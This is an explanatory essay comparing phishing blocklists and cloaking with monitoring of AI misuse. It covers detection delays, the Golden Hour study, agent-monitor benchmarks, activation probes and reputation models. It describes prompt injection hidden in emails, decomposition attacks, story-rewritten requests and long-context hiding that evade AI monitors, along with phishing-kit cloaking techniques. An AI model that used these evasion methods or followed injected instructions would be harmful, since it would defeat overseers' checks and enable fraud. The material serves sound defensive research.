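Early blocklists were often slower than the attacks. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (Sheng and colleagues, 2009) tested eight browser toolbars on 191 phishing sites less than 30 minutes old. At the start, most of the blocklists caught less than 20 percent of the sites. Twelve hours later, each list contained between 47 and 83 percent of them.

However, 63 percent of the phishing campaigns in the sample lasted less than two hours. A list that covered 83 percent of the sites after twelve hours must therefore have included many whose campaigns were already over.

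Two of the toolbars also used heuristics, rules that classify a page by its features even if it is not on a blocklist. These two caught significantly more phishing sites at the start. In this test, neither the blocklists nor the heuristics wrongly flagged any of 15,345 legitimate addresses. The sites that the heuristics caught took a long time to appear on the blocklists, which left users of the other tools unprotected in the meantime.

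### The Golden Hour study

To estimate F(*d*), researchers need to know when victims arrive as well as when the list adds the site. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observed victims' visits through the web traffic of the company being imitated. Many phishing pages load pictures, fonts or scripts directly from the real website, and some send the victim there afterwards, so the company receives requests that reveal visits to the phishing page. Their system, Golden Hour, picks these requests out of the company's traffic and matches them with lists of known phishing addresses.

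They analysed traffic from October 2018 to September 2019 at a large financial services company, which *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) identifies as PayPal. The data covered 404,628 phishing addresses and about 39 percent of the known phishing hostnames that targeted the company. The researchers report 4.8 million victims, but their breakdown shows that this figure counts events from devices or sessions that the company could link to a customer, so the number of people may have been smaller.

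The average attack ran as follows, with the clock set to zero when the address first appeared in a feed from the APWG or the company itself:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 h 42 min before detection | First visit by someone other than a victim, probably the attacker testing the page |
| 8 h 44 min before | First visit by a victim |
| 0 | Detection |
| About 7 h after | Browser warnings reach their full effect |
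| 12 h 26 min after | Last visit by a victim |

An average attack thus lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last, and nearly nine of those hours passed before detection. The researchers found that 37.73 percent of victim traffic came after detection, which leaves about 62 percent before it. (They also give the earlier share as 62.73 percent, which makes the total slightly more than 100.)

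Most of the wait before the first warnings is probably the time it takes to discover the site. On average, 9.62 hours passed between the first email of a campaign and the first report from a recipient. In the PhishTime experiment, Oest and colleagues reported their artificial sites themselves, and the lists then took an average of 55 minutes to flag sites that used no evasion. Cloaking and similar methods raised that average to as much as 2 hours 58 minutes.

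Warnings began to help within an hour of detection. The researchers measured the ratio of successful attacks in browsers with built-in protection to successful attacks in all browsers, setting its level just before detection at 100 percent. The ratio fell to 72 percent one hour after detection and 44 percent after two hours, and it stayed below 10 percent from the seventh hour.

### Working the formula

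In this study, F(*d*) is about 0.62 at the moment of detection, so about 38 percent of the harm is still to come. If warnings took full effect at that moment, with the 93 percent coverage that Safe Browsing reached on desktop computers in PhishTime, they would prevent 0.93 × 0.38 ≈ 35 percent of the total harm. Perfect coverage would raise that only to 38 percent.

Halving the delay, to 4 hours and 22 minutes, would help much more. If visits arrive evenly in the hours before detection, only 31 percent of victims would have visited by then. The same list would prevent 64 percent of the harm (0.93 × 0.69).

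The estimate of 35 percent is too high in one respect, because real warnings took hours to reach full effect. It is too low in another, because Golden Hour recorded only people whose browsers loaded the page and so missed anyone who turned back at a warning. Suppose that after detection, warnings stopped one person for every person who got through. For every 100 recorded victims, 62 came before detection and 38 after it, so warnings would have stopped another 38. Of these 138 potential victims, 45 percent came before detection, so instant warnings could have protected up to 55 percent. The actual warnings would have protected 28 percent.

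F(*d*) also depends on whether harm means a stolen password or stolen money. At least 7.42 percent of the visitors whom the company could identify later suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average 5.19 days after visiting the phishing page. The fastest attackers took less than an hour, but most of the money was still in the accounts when the lists detected the site. A company that learns which customers visited a phishing page can therefore secure their accounts even after the attacker has their passwords. The researchers reported tens of thousands of these visits to the company so that it could do this, and the company adopted the system permanently.

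### Averages over attacks and averages over victims

Oest and colleagues also grouped the phishing addresses by domain and ranked the groups by visits from known customers. The top 10 percent of groups received 89.13 percent of the visits. An average over attacks therefore mostly reflects small attacks that did little of the damage.

Suppose ten phishing attacks would have 1,000 victims in total without a blocklist, 891 from one attack and 109 from the other nine. A list blocks the nine small attacks before anyone visits them, but blocks the large one only after 90 percent of its victims have visited. Averaged over attacks, the list prevents 91 percent of the harm. Averaged over victims, it prevents about 20 percent, because it saves 109 people from the small attacks and 89 from the large one.

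The same delay can also allow much more harm in one campaign than in another. The largest campaign in the study lasted 259 days and averaged 560 recorded visits a day, so a warning after nine hours could still have protected nearly everyone. Another campaign received all of its 49,627 recorded visits within a single day, and many of them could have happened before a warning at nine hours.

The measured duration also depends on how researchers group addresses. The average attack lasted 21 hours, but the average campaign, counted by domain, lasted 13.55 days. When the researchers reported addresses from the largest campaigns, the attackers had often moved to a new folder or subdomain by the time the blocklists added the old one. Each move restarts the blocklist operator's delay, while the campaign continues and its harm accumulates.

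Means and medians can differ just as widely. Lee and colleagues followed 286,237 phishing addresses from the APWG's feed over five months, visiting them every 30 minutes. Safe Browsing listed 18.4 percent of them. Its mean delay was 108.73 hours, about four and a half days, but its median was 5.80 hours, because a small number of very late entries raised the mean.

Lee and colleagues conclude that 83.93 percent of phishing sites were already offline before Safe Browsing detected them. But in one passage they describe this as the share of sites that had gone offline by the mean detection time. If they calculated it that way, the figure overstates the problem, because half of the listings came within six hours.

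### Checking addresses in real time

Google (2024) wrote on its security blog that Chrome had updated its local copy of the list every 30 to 60 minutes, while most unsafe sites existed for less than 10 minutes. Even if Google lists such a site the moment it opens, a browser that updates every 30 minutes has at most a one-in-three chance of receiving the entry before the site disappears, and one that updates hourly has at most a one-in-six chance.

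In March 2024, Google began checking web addresses against its blocklist on its own servers for everyone who uses Chrome's standard protection, so new entries protect people immediately. The list can also grow without taking up more space on their devices.

The obvious cost is privacy, because the browser now has to contact a server about many of the pages a person visits. Google's solution is to split the information between two companies:

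1. Chrome first looks in a cache on the device, which can settle many checks without contacting a server.
2. If that fails, it computes the shortened hashes of the address and encrypts them so that only Safe Browsing can read them.
3. It sends the encrypted hashes to a relay that the internet company Fastly operates. Fastly can see the user's network address but can't read the hashes.
4. The relay removes the network address and other identifying details and forwards the hashes to Google.
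5. Safe Browsing decrypts the hashes and compares them with its current list. It doesn't learn which user sent them.

The arrangement keeps browsing private as long as Google and Fastly don't combine what they know. If the server repeatedly fails to respond, Chrome goes back to the downloaded list for a while.

Real-time checking removes only the distribution delay. According to Google's post, the standard mode flags only sites that Safe Browsing has already confirmed as unsafe. An optional mode, Enhanced protection, sends Google more data and uses machine learning to judge sites that are too new for the list or that hide their content from its crawlers. It can therefore also shorten the time it takes to discover a site and reach a verdict.

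The benefit depends on how long phishing sites stay online. A new entry waits on average half an update interval, or 15 to 30 minutes, before it reaches a browser. That is a small part of the nine hours before detection in the Golden Hour study, but a site that lasts ten minutes would be gone by then. Google did not publish how it measured lifetimes. Lee and colleagues found a median lifetime of 5.46 hours, but they started counting only when a site appeared in the APWG's feed and checked it every half hour, so they would have missed many of the briefest sites.

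Google expected real-time checks to block 25 percent more phishing attempts, according to *The Average Malicious Website Exists for Less Than 10 Minutes*, a post by the security training company KnowBe4. Later studies do not show whether this forecast came true. Lee and colleagues used the downloaded version of the list, so their results don't apply to the real-time check. A proper test would compare the two kinds of checking on the same sites.

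The October 2026 measurements by Kaur and colleagues better reflect current protection because they used a recent version of Chrome with Enhanced protection turned on. Chrome flagged 44.1 percent of sites that impersonated banks or card companies at first, and 69.8 percent within seven days. The median time to a warning was about 30 hours, presumably among the sites that Chrome had not flagged at first. For fake home-improvement businesses, the median was about 142 hours, and Chrome flagged only 12 percent of them within the week.

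Google had the researchers' reports, so the remaining delay seems to come mainly from deciding whether a site is phishing, and distributing the list faster can't shorten that.

### When the answer has already gone out

An AI developer's synchronous monitor avoids this delay, except for any text the user reads before the monitor interrupts an answer. Discovery is immediate, the verdict comes before the answer, and there is no list to distribute. With F(*d*) = 0, the formula reduces to S = *c*, so the harm prevented depends only on coverage.

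Asynchronous review brings the delay back, and the delay matters more for a single dangerous answer than for a phishing page. A late phishing warning still protects later visitors, but an AI answer goes to one user, all at once. If the answer contains everything the user needs, F(*d*) jumps from 0 to 1 on delivery, so a review one minute later prevents no more of that disclosure than a review one month later.

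Late detection is still useful when a user needs many answers. Suppose someone spreads 40 harmful requests evenly over ten days, and a review leads to a ban after one day. The user has received four answers, and the ban prevents the other 36. If each answer matters equally and the user doesn't return with a new account, S is 90 percent. But if the first four answers were enough to carry out the plan, the ban prevents none of the harm they enable.

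A crime may also happen some time after the model's answer, as the fraudulent transactions happened some time after the passwords were stolen. A developer that discovers its model helped with a planned break-in could warn the target before it happens. But the developer may not know who the target is, whereas the company in the Golden Hour study could identify its own customers and secure their accounts.

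Developers need a synchronous check for misuse where one answer could do great damage. Asynchronous review is better suited to campaigns that build up gradually.

### Harm that builds up while an agent works

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. The harm it does can build up over a session, which gives a monitor several chances to step in. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested how well monitors use these chances.

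Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless on their own. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user.

The researchers define a "harm window" for each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself and closes when the agent carries out the attacker's final goal. In one transcript of 72 messages, numbered from 0, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and announces at message 25 that it will send the email to a company's employees. It then collects their passwords and logs in to the company's portal. At message 68 it emails stolen financial data to the attacker. The window runs from message 25 to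 message 68, so a flag at message 14 is early and one at message 71 is late.

For decomposition attacks, the AI model Claude Opus 5 marked the start of the window without seeing the attacker's stated goal or the existing label for the final step. It had to choose a message in which the agent announces an action, because a flag there can still stop the action. Public research and unsent drafts did not count as harm. The model found no concretely harmful action in 105 of 1,164 transcripts, and the researchers left these out of the timing results.

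Deciding where harm starts is partly a matter of judgment. When a model from another company labelled 40 of the transcripts independently, it chose exactly the same message in 27. Prompt injections are simpler to label, because harm begins when the agent first acts on the hidden instruction.

The table shows where the first flag came in the remaining 1,059 decomposition attacks, with Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 as the monitor. The researchers set each threshold on separate harmless transcripts, aiming to flag 10 percent of them.

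| What the monitor judges | Early | In the window | Late | Never | Harmless transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| The intent behind the whole conversation so far | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| The agent's latest action, given the conversation so far | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Suspicious quotations that a first pass has picked out | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

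Late flags are rare, at no more than 3 percent for any main monitor, including those that used another model, Qwen3.6. The common timing error is therefore flagging too early, whereas blocklists tend to flag too late. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor no credit for an early flag, but it is the best result for preventing harm, because blocking the session at that point leaves F(*d*) at 0. If early flags count, the monitor that judges intent stops 92.6 percent of the attacks before the final goal, even though only 3.8 percent of its first flags fall in the window.

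Most early flags were also reasonable. Of the 21 the researchers examined, 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or searching for a target's credentials. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one was plainly unjustified.

Early flags can still interrupt sessions that would have ended harmlessly. The researchers copied harmful transcripts and changed them so that the agent refuses at the point where the window would have opened. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 percent of these copies before the refusal. The monitor that judged intent often treated the refusal as suspicious, rating it 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on nearly all models. It seems to have taken the agent's explanation for refusing as confirmation that the task was harmful.

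The monitor that judged the agent's latest action flagged 94 percent of prompt injection attacks inside the window, while the one that judged the conversation's intent did little better than chance. The harmless transcripts contained the same hidden instructions, but the agent had ignored them, so a monitor could not tell the two groups apart by wording alone.

These results cover only attacks that don't adapt to the monitors, and the researchers caution that good scores do not show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to defeat it. In the decomposition attacks, one model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of the agents' tool calls. Few services could tolerate flags on 10 percent of harmless sessions, and when the limit was 2 percent, most of the main Gemma 4 monitors had no workable threshold.

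The benchmark also measures time in messages, on the assumption that a flag stops the agent immediately. But an agent may finish its task in minutes, and a review an hour later would then be too late even if it flagged the right message.

How often a monitor checks matters as much as how quickly it decides. Rereading a whole conversation after every message takes more compute as the conversation grows, so a developer might check less often. The median harm window was ten messages long for decomposition attacks but only two for prompt injections. A monitor that checked every tenth message would always have a chance to act during a ten-message window, but it would have one during a two-message window only about one time in five. An agent monitor can therefore miss attacks that begin and end between two checks, just as a downloaded blocklist can miss attacks that begin and end between two updates.

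## Cloaking: showing the checker something harmless

A crawler can reach a new phishing site within seconds and still find nothing to report if the site uses cloaking, which means showing harmless content to the checker and harmful content to the victim. Suppose a blocklist's crawler requests the fake bank page on the florist's server. The phishing kit detects that the request comes from a data centre and returns an error message. A minute later, a customer of the bank opens the same link on a phone and gets the login form.

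Attackers often combine cloaking with redirection and obfuscation. Redirection lets many links lead to one page, which makes each link look less suspicious. Obfuscation disguises the page's content, for instance by encrypting parts of its code so that software has trouble analysing it. A crawler can follow a redirect to its end and run disguised code as a browser would, but neither step exposes the phishing page if the server has sent the crawler a harmless one instead.

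Most of the 183 pages that avoided prompt blocking in the first stage of PhishTime used more than one evasion method. Oest and colleagues found that 177 had links that redirected and at least 146 used server-side cloaking. They detected the cloaking by comparing a crawler in a cloud data centre, which could not get the phishing content, with a mobile connection or an anonymising network service, which could.

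### Recognising the crawler

In server-side cloaking, the attacker's server selects what to send before the visitor receives anything. Every web request comes from a network address. It usually includes a short text that identifies the browser, and often the address of the page the visitor came from. The phishing kit compares these details with a list of known crawlers and security companies.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) found such checks in 2,831 of 2,933 phishing kits, or 96.5 percent. The figure is that high largely because all 2,421 kits from the technology company Cisco had the checks. In the other collection, 410 of 512 kits had them, or 80 percent.

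*PhishFarm* (2019), by Oest, Safaei and colleagues, measured how well these checks work using 2,380 harmless copies of PayPal pages. Each site used one of six filters based on real phishing kits. One filter let everyone in, for comparison. The others admitted only phones, only desktop computers in the United States, only desktop computers elsewhere, only visitors who were not on a list of known crawlers, or only browsers that ran JavaScript. The researchers reported the sites to ten anti-phishing organisations and watched for browser warnings. On average, cloaking made a site more than 55 percent less likely to be blocklisted.

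The researchers reported each group of sites to a single organisation, so a missing warning could mean that the cloaking had worked or that the organisation had not passed the report on. They shared their findings with the organisations, and several got better at detecting these filters.

PhishTime found that simple cloaking no longer did much against desktop blocklists. Oest and colleagues launched sites that only phones could open, and Safe Browsing flagged all of them on desktop computers. Chrome and Safari on phones flagged none, even though only phone users could have fallen for these pages.

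Combining methods worked somewhat better for the attacker. Desktop Safe Browsing flagged 84.3 percent of sites that combined simple cloaking with a redirect and a block on known crawlers, compared with 94.2 percent of sites that used simple cloaking alone. Part of this gap comes from the failure in September 2019, which affected one of the four rounds with redirects but only one of the six without.

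### Waiting for a human

Client-side cloaking happens in the visitor's browser. The server can send everybody the same code, which then determines what to display. It might show a blank page until the visitor moves the mouse, then show the login form.

*CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that detects cloaking code. A program normally follows only the branch whose condition is true, so if a page waits for mouse movement before showing its phishing content, a crawler that never moves a mouse sees only a blank page. CrawlPhish forces the code through every branch and compares screenshots of the results. If one branch reveals a phishing page that another hides, the site uses cloaking. The system had a false positive rate of 1.45 percent and missed 1.75 percent of cloaked sites.

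The researchers ran it on 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019 and found client-side cloaking on 35,067 of them. The share of sites with cloaking rose from 23.32 percent in 2018 to 33.70 percent in 2019. All of these sites came from the APWG's feed, so somebody had already reported them. The count excludes any sites hidden well enough to stay out of the feed.

CrawlPhish sorts the methods into eight types in three categories:

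- **User interaction:** the page waits for a click, a mouse movement or a response to a pop-up window.
- **Fingerprinting:** the code examines the browser's cookies, its description of itself or the page it came from.
- **Bot behaviour:** the page appears only after a delay, or only on some visits at random. A crawler that leaves quickly or visits once may miss it.

The share of cloaked sites that relied on user interaction grew from 40 percent in 2018 to 61 percent in 2019. The researchers think attackers favoured this method because human behaviour is harder for crawlers to imitate than a browser's settings.

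Much of the code was shared between sites. The researchers sorted it into 1,128 groups of similar programs, and the largest fifth of the groups accounted for about three-quarters of the cloaked sites. This helps defenders because a crawler that gets past the cloaking in one popular kit can do so on every site built with that kit. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (Nahapetyan et al., 2025) describes a system that groups phishing pages by kit with 97 percent accuracy.

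Before CrawlPhish, Oest and colleagues had already tested how blocklists respond to sites that wait for a human. They found eight such sites among the 96 real pages that no list flagged before the pages went offline. Five showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. Two asked for a click in a pop-up window, and one waited for the mouse to move.

In November 2019 the researchers tested these three methods on artificial sites, in seven groups of 54. Three groups used one method each, three more added a block on known crawlers, and the seventh used only the crawler block. Safe Browsing and SmartScreen flagged every site in the seventh group. Within seven days, neither Safe Browsing nor Opera flagged any of the 324 sites that waited for human behaviour. SmartScreen flagged 42.6 percent of the sites with a CAPTCHA and no crawler block, but it did so by classifying the obfuscated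 code around the CAPTCHA as malware, not by solving the CAPTCHA.

A site that waited for mouse movement received 37 requests on average, and the server answered 34 of them normally. The operators' crawlers had therefore found these sites and downloaded their code, but never triggered the phishing page.

Cloaking is useful to an attacker only if victims get past it. The CrawlPhish researchers asked 1,000 paid online workers to open three harmless pages that hid the words "Hello World" behind the same three methods. Of the 879 whose browsers could open the pages, all saw the text that appeared when the mouse moved, and 97.7 percent got past a fake CAPTCHA. Only 42.6 percent saw the text behind the pop-up. An attacker who used the pop-up would lose more than half of the possible victims, while one who used either of the other methods would lose almost none.

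### Imitating victims and imitating crawlers

The obvious reply is to make the crawler look like a victim. A single disguise isn't enough, because one site may admit only Japanese phone users and another only Americans on home connections. Nakano, Koide and Chiba (2025), in *PhishParrot*, use a language model to choose the disguise:

1. The system makes a first visit and records details of the domain, the network traffic and the page.
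2. It searches a database of earlier visits for similar sites, and picks five visits that reached phishing content and five that cloaking turned away.
3. It gives these examples to the language model, which suggests a browser, a country and a type of internet connection.
4. It visits the site again with those settings and passes the result to a phishing detector.

In March 2025 the researchers tested PhishParrot on 32,487 suspicious addresses over 21 days. With one detector, it classified 92.7 percent of them correctly. With the same detector, an ordinary crawler in an American data centre classified 58.9 percent correctly, and a crawler with randomly chosen user settings classified 64.4 percent correctly. Imitating a random user therefore helped much less than imitating the kind of user the attacker was targeting.

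PhishParrot's gain may not come entirely from defeating cloaking. It raised the share of phishing sites caught from 61.9 to 95.0 percent, as expected of a system that gets past cloaks. But it also cut the false positive rate from 47.6 to 10.4 percent, and there is no obvious reason why getting past a cloak should prevent so many false alarms. PhishParrot also deals mainly with server-side checks, so it may not reach phishing content that appears only after a click.

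Zhang, Sun and colleagues took the opposite approach and made users look like crawlers. Their browser extension, Spartacus, adds a word that phishing kits associate with crawlers, such as "bot", to the browser's description of itself. It also removes the address of the page the user came from. The phishing site then treats the user as a crawler and hides its content.

Between November 2020 and July 2021, a browser with the Spartacus extension visited 160,728 reported phishing addresses, and 82.3 percent of them displayed nothing malicious. The researchers submitted 45,526 of the addresses to Safe Browsing and to VirusTotal, which combines many security scanners. These services detected only 46.8 percent within five days. Of the 4,674 sites that Spartacus could not avoid, the services detected 4,598, and the other 76 turned out not to be phishing. Existing defences could therefore already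 catch the phishing sites that lacked effective cloaking.

Pretending to be a crawler could also break legitimate websites. In a test on 60,848 popular domains, 274 (about 0.45 percent) blocked the extension or displayed a different layout.

Attackers who relax their filters to reach Spartacus users also let in more of the crawlers that the filters were meant to stop. They could instead switch to client-side cloaking, which the extension does not address. Spartacus was also tested when attackers had little reason to look for it.

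### What cloaking needs

For cloaking to work, three things must be true:

1. The checker and the victim receive separate copies of the page.
2. The attacker can tell the checker from the victim.
3. The attacker controls what each of them receives.

(In client-side cloaking both copies can contain the same code, but they run separately and display different things.)

PhishParrot and Spartacus both make it harder to tell the checker from the victim. Another defence runs the detector in the victim's own browser, where it checks the same copy of the page that the victim sees. The attacker therefore can't hide the login form from the detector without also hiding it from the victim. *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection* (2024) traces this idea back to the phishing filter in Internet Explorer 7.

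AI monitors resemble this kind of detector much more than they resemble a crawler.

Cloaking depends on the checker and the target receiving separate copies. A user sends an AI model one request, and if the developer gives the same text to the model and the monitor, this condition isn't met. The copies can differ if the monitor reads only a summary or part of a long document, although the user doesn't normally choose what gets left out. They can also differ if an AI agent opens a web page and the monitor loads it again for itself, because the site's owner could send the monitor a harmless version. The developer can avoid this by giving the monitor the copy that the agent received.

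A phishing server receives separate visits from the checker and the victim, and tries to tell them apart so that it can show the checker something harmless. A user of an AI model sends a single text that both the model and the monitor read, so the user can't show them different things. The model and the monitor may still understand that text differently, which could allow a weaker form of cloaking.

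The user writes the request, but any change they make to the monitor's copy also changes the model's. The developer's model writes the answer, so the user can influence it only indirectly, and an output check can examine it. Some classifiers read the request and the answer together.

People who misuse an AI model therefore mostly can't use cloaking in the strict sense, though their harmful requests can still look harmless to a monitor for other reasons. One way to tell cloaking from these other problems is to ask whether the problem would disappear if the checker received exactly what the victim or the model receives, as it usually would with a cloaked phishing page.

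### A monitor that understands less than the model

Developers often use small models as monitors to save money, so the monitored model may understand a request that the monitor does not. The request might be in a language the monitor handles badly, or the harmful part might be buried in a very long document.

This is closer to obfuscation than to cloaking. In obfuscation, every visitor receives the same code, but some software can't interpret it. The effect is similar to cloaking, since the monitor finds only harmless content where the model finds something harmful, but here the monitor already has the full text. Giving it the model's copy would change nothing, so the remedy is a monitor that can interpret more.

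Kramár and colleagues give some idea of how large this gap can be. They wanted to detect harmful cyber requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, and as one comparison they asked separate language models to classify the requests. A second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55 percent. On short attacks, they missed 9 and 11 percent respectively.

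A larger model wasn't always better. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16 percent of the short attacks, almost twice as many as Flash, but flagged only about half as many of the harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Pro may have interpreted the requests as well as Flash did but had a higher threshold for calling them harmful.

### Reading the model's own activations

An activation probe is one way to close this gap without a second large model. It reads the monitored model's internal numbers, so it can use information that model has already computed about the request. If Gemini interprets a disguised request well enough to help with it, its activations may contain signs of the request's real meaning, though the probe still has to be able to recognise them.

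The researchers trained their probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini, using requests that experts or other processes had labelled as harmful or harmless. Very long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, caused most of the difficulty. Training on them worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, so the researchers looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

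A probe that averages over all tokens has an obvious weakness here. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten form a harmful passage and score 5 each, while the other 990 score −1. The average is

(10 × 5 + 990 × (−1)) / 1,000 = −0.94

With a threshold of 0, the prompt passes. A longer document around the same passage would bring the average even closer to −1.

One alternative, which the researchers call MultiMax, uses only the highest scores. A small neural network first turns each token's activations into a shorter list of numbers, *y*. The probe has several lists of learned weights, *v*₁ to *v*ₕ, and each picks out the token that scores highest on it:

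score = max(*v*₁·*y*) + max(*v*₂·*y*) + … + max(*v*ₕ·*y*)

Adding harmless text can't lower a high score, but every extra token could score high by accident. A very long harmless prompt may therefore trigger a flag.

The probe the researchers selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens, with learned weights that favour the more informative tokens, and uses the highest average. In the example, the stretch covering the harmful passage scores 5, so the probe flags the prompt. A single stray token has less influence because the probe averages it with its neighbours.

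The table compares these designs with the two separate language models. The "rewritten attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories to hide their purpose.

| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
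| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% |
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe, highest tokens (20 sets of weights) | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average (selected) | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |

The selected probe did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on long and short attacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It missed 2.4 percent of attacks disguised with existing jailbreak methods, compared with 8.7 percent for Flash. On the researchers' combined measure of error, the probe and Flash were comparable, at 2.6 and 2.0 percent. That measure weights a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it can be low even when some kinds of attack often get through.

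Results on the rewritten attacks are less encouraging, as the probe missed 42.5 percent of them, slightly more than Flash Lite. Another automated check had confirmed that the model's answers to these requests were harmful, so the model had evidently processed the requests well enough to help. Either the activations contained no clear sign of harm, or the probe had not learned to detect it.

When the researchers sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8 percent of cases in which the probe was least certain, the combined error was lower than that of either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best design it found performed about as well as their own.

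Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests covered only cyber misuse and only the input to the model, not its answers. They did not test whether a probe could flag an answer partway through. They also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. Probes thus take little compute and give a monitor access to more of what the model recognises, but the monitor may still miss some of it.

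### Splitting a task into harmless parts

The decomposition attacks in the agent benchmark by Pramod and colleagues split a task into requests that each look harmless on their own. An attacker might ask how a piece of software works in one request, for a routine script in another, and for help with an error message in a third.

The monitor and the model receive the same request here, and the request is harmless by itself, so this isn't cloaking. The harm comes from combining the requests, so the monitor has to judge several of them together. A more capable monitor would not help if it still judged each request separately, and neither would a probe, since the model may not recognise the larger plan either.

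Splitting a harmful task into separate requests loosely resembles using many redirect links for one phishing page. A crawler can follow any of those links to the harmful page, but a single request from a split task may not lead to anything harmful.

When all the parts are in one conversation, more context can help the monitor a great deal. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, the monitor missed far fewer of these attacks when it judged the agent's latest action in light of the whole conversation than when it judged the latest message alone.

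Tests by Kramár and colleagues suggest that misuse spread over a conversation remains difficult to detect even with the full text. The test conversations began with harmless or ambiguous questions and became openly malicious over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5 percent of them and the selected probe missed 26.3 percent, while each missed 8.6 percent of short attacks. A carefully split task would be even harder to detect, because it might never become openly malicious.

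A developer can't simply make the monitor more suspicious of long conversations about security, because monitors already flag some harmless ones. The researchers also wrote conversations that seemed to be heading towards an attack but stayed harmless. Flash flagged 19.7 percent of these and the probe flagged 11.5 percent. Those percentages match 12 and 7 false flags out of only 61 conversations, so the difference is probably just five conversations.

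If the user spreads the parts over several accounts or several companies' models, there may be no single monitor that receives them all, and the problem becomes finding them.

### A purpose outside the conversation

Sometimes the text contains no evidence of what the user intends. The hired tester and the criminal from the earlier example may send the same request for a program that exploits a security hole. Suppose half the people who send it are testers and half are criminals. A monitor that reads only the text can't tell them apart. If it treats them all the same way, it will either block every tester or let every criminal through, and if it decides at random, it will still be wrong half the time on average.

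This isn't cloaking either, since the monitor sees the same thing the model receives. Nor is the problem that the monitor understands too little, because even a perfect reader could not find information that isn't there. The closest case among online scams is the NFT rug pull, which also leaves almost nothing for a detector to find in advance.

The short security questions in the Gemini tests are an easier version of this problem, because security experts were able to label them harmless from the text alone. Experts could not label two identical requests differently. The questions included requests to explain a past break-in or to check code for weaknesses. Flash still flagged 14.1 percent of them, and the selected probe flagged 6.7 percent.

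A user can also lie about their purpose, for example by claiming to have permission to test a system. This is closer to obfuscation than to cloaking, because the model and the monitor receive the same lie. A capable monitor may detect that the story is inconsistent or doesn't fit the requests. If the story is plausible, the monitor needs facts from outside the text, such as whether the system's owner hired this person.

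## Reputation: judging the sender instead of the content

A hired tester and a criminal can send the same request, but they have different employers and histories. Reputation, a judgment based on the history and identity of a sender, address or account, can help tell them apart. It also helps when the content is hidden, as on a cloaked page.

### What the history of an address reveals

According to Oest and colleagues, operators of anti-phishing systems consider the age of a domain, misleading words in its address, and any past abuse connected with the address or the server behind it. Registration records also show when somebody bought the domain and which company, the registrar, sold it.

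These clues can help separate domains that attackers bought from websites that they broke into. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* examined 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024 and classified 66.1 percent of them as bought for abuse. Such a domain had at least one of four features:

- It contained the name of a frequently imitated brand.
- It contained a slightly altered version of such a name.
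- It contained no recognisable English word.
- Somebody had registered it at the same time, and through the same registrar, as other domains with similar names.

A registrar could check for all of these before any phishing page exists. They are rough signs, though, since an honest business with a Polish name may well have no English word in its address. The study also counted every domain without any of the four features as hacked, so the remaining 33.9 percent is uncertain.

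Half of the domains that attackers had bought were on a blocklist within 16.3 days of registration, while the median for hacked domains was 86 days. The delay for a hacked domain includes the time before it was hacked, so we can't infer much from the gap about how quickly blocklists respond to each kind of site.

### New names are cheap

An attacker who loses a domain can buy another, in some cases for $1. The economists' version of this problem comes from Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They modelled an online community whose members meet in random pairs, and in each meeting a member can cooperate or cheat:

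| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You gain 1 | You lose 1 |
| You cheat | You gain 2 | You gain 0 |

Everyone can look up the full record of the name the other person is using. In every round some members leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

If names are permanent, members can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. A cheat gains 2 instead of 1, then must accept a loss of 1 in the next round, when an honest member would gain 1. Cheating therefore brings an extra 1 in the first round but leaves the cheat 2 worse off in the next, so it isn't worthwhile for anyone with at least an even chance of still being there.

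If players can change names freely, a cheat never has to take the punishment. People cooperate with newcomers, so the cheat can return under a new name and cheat again for another payoff of 2.

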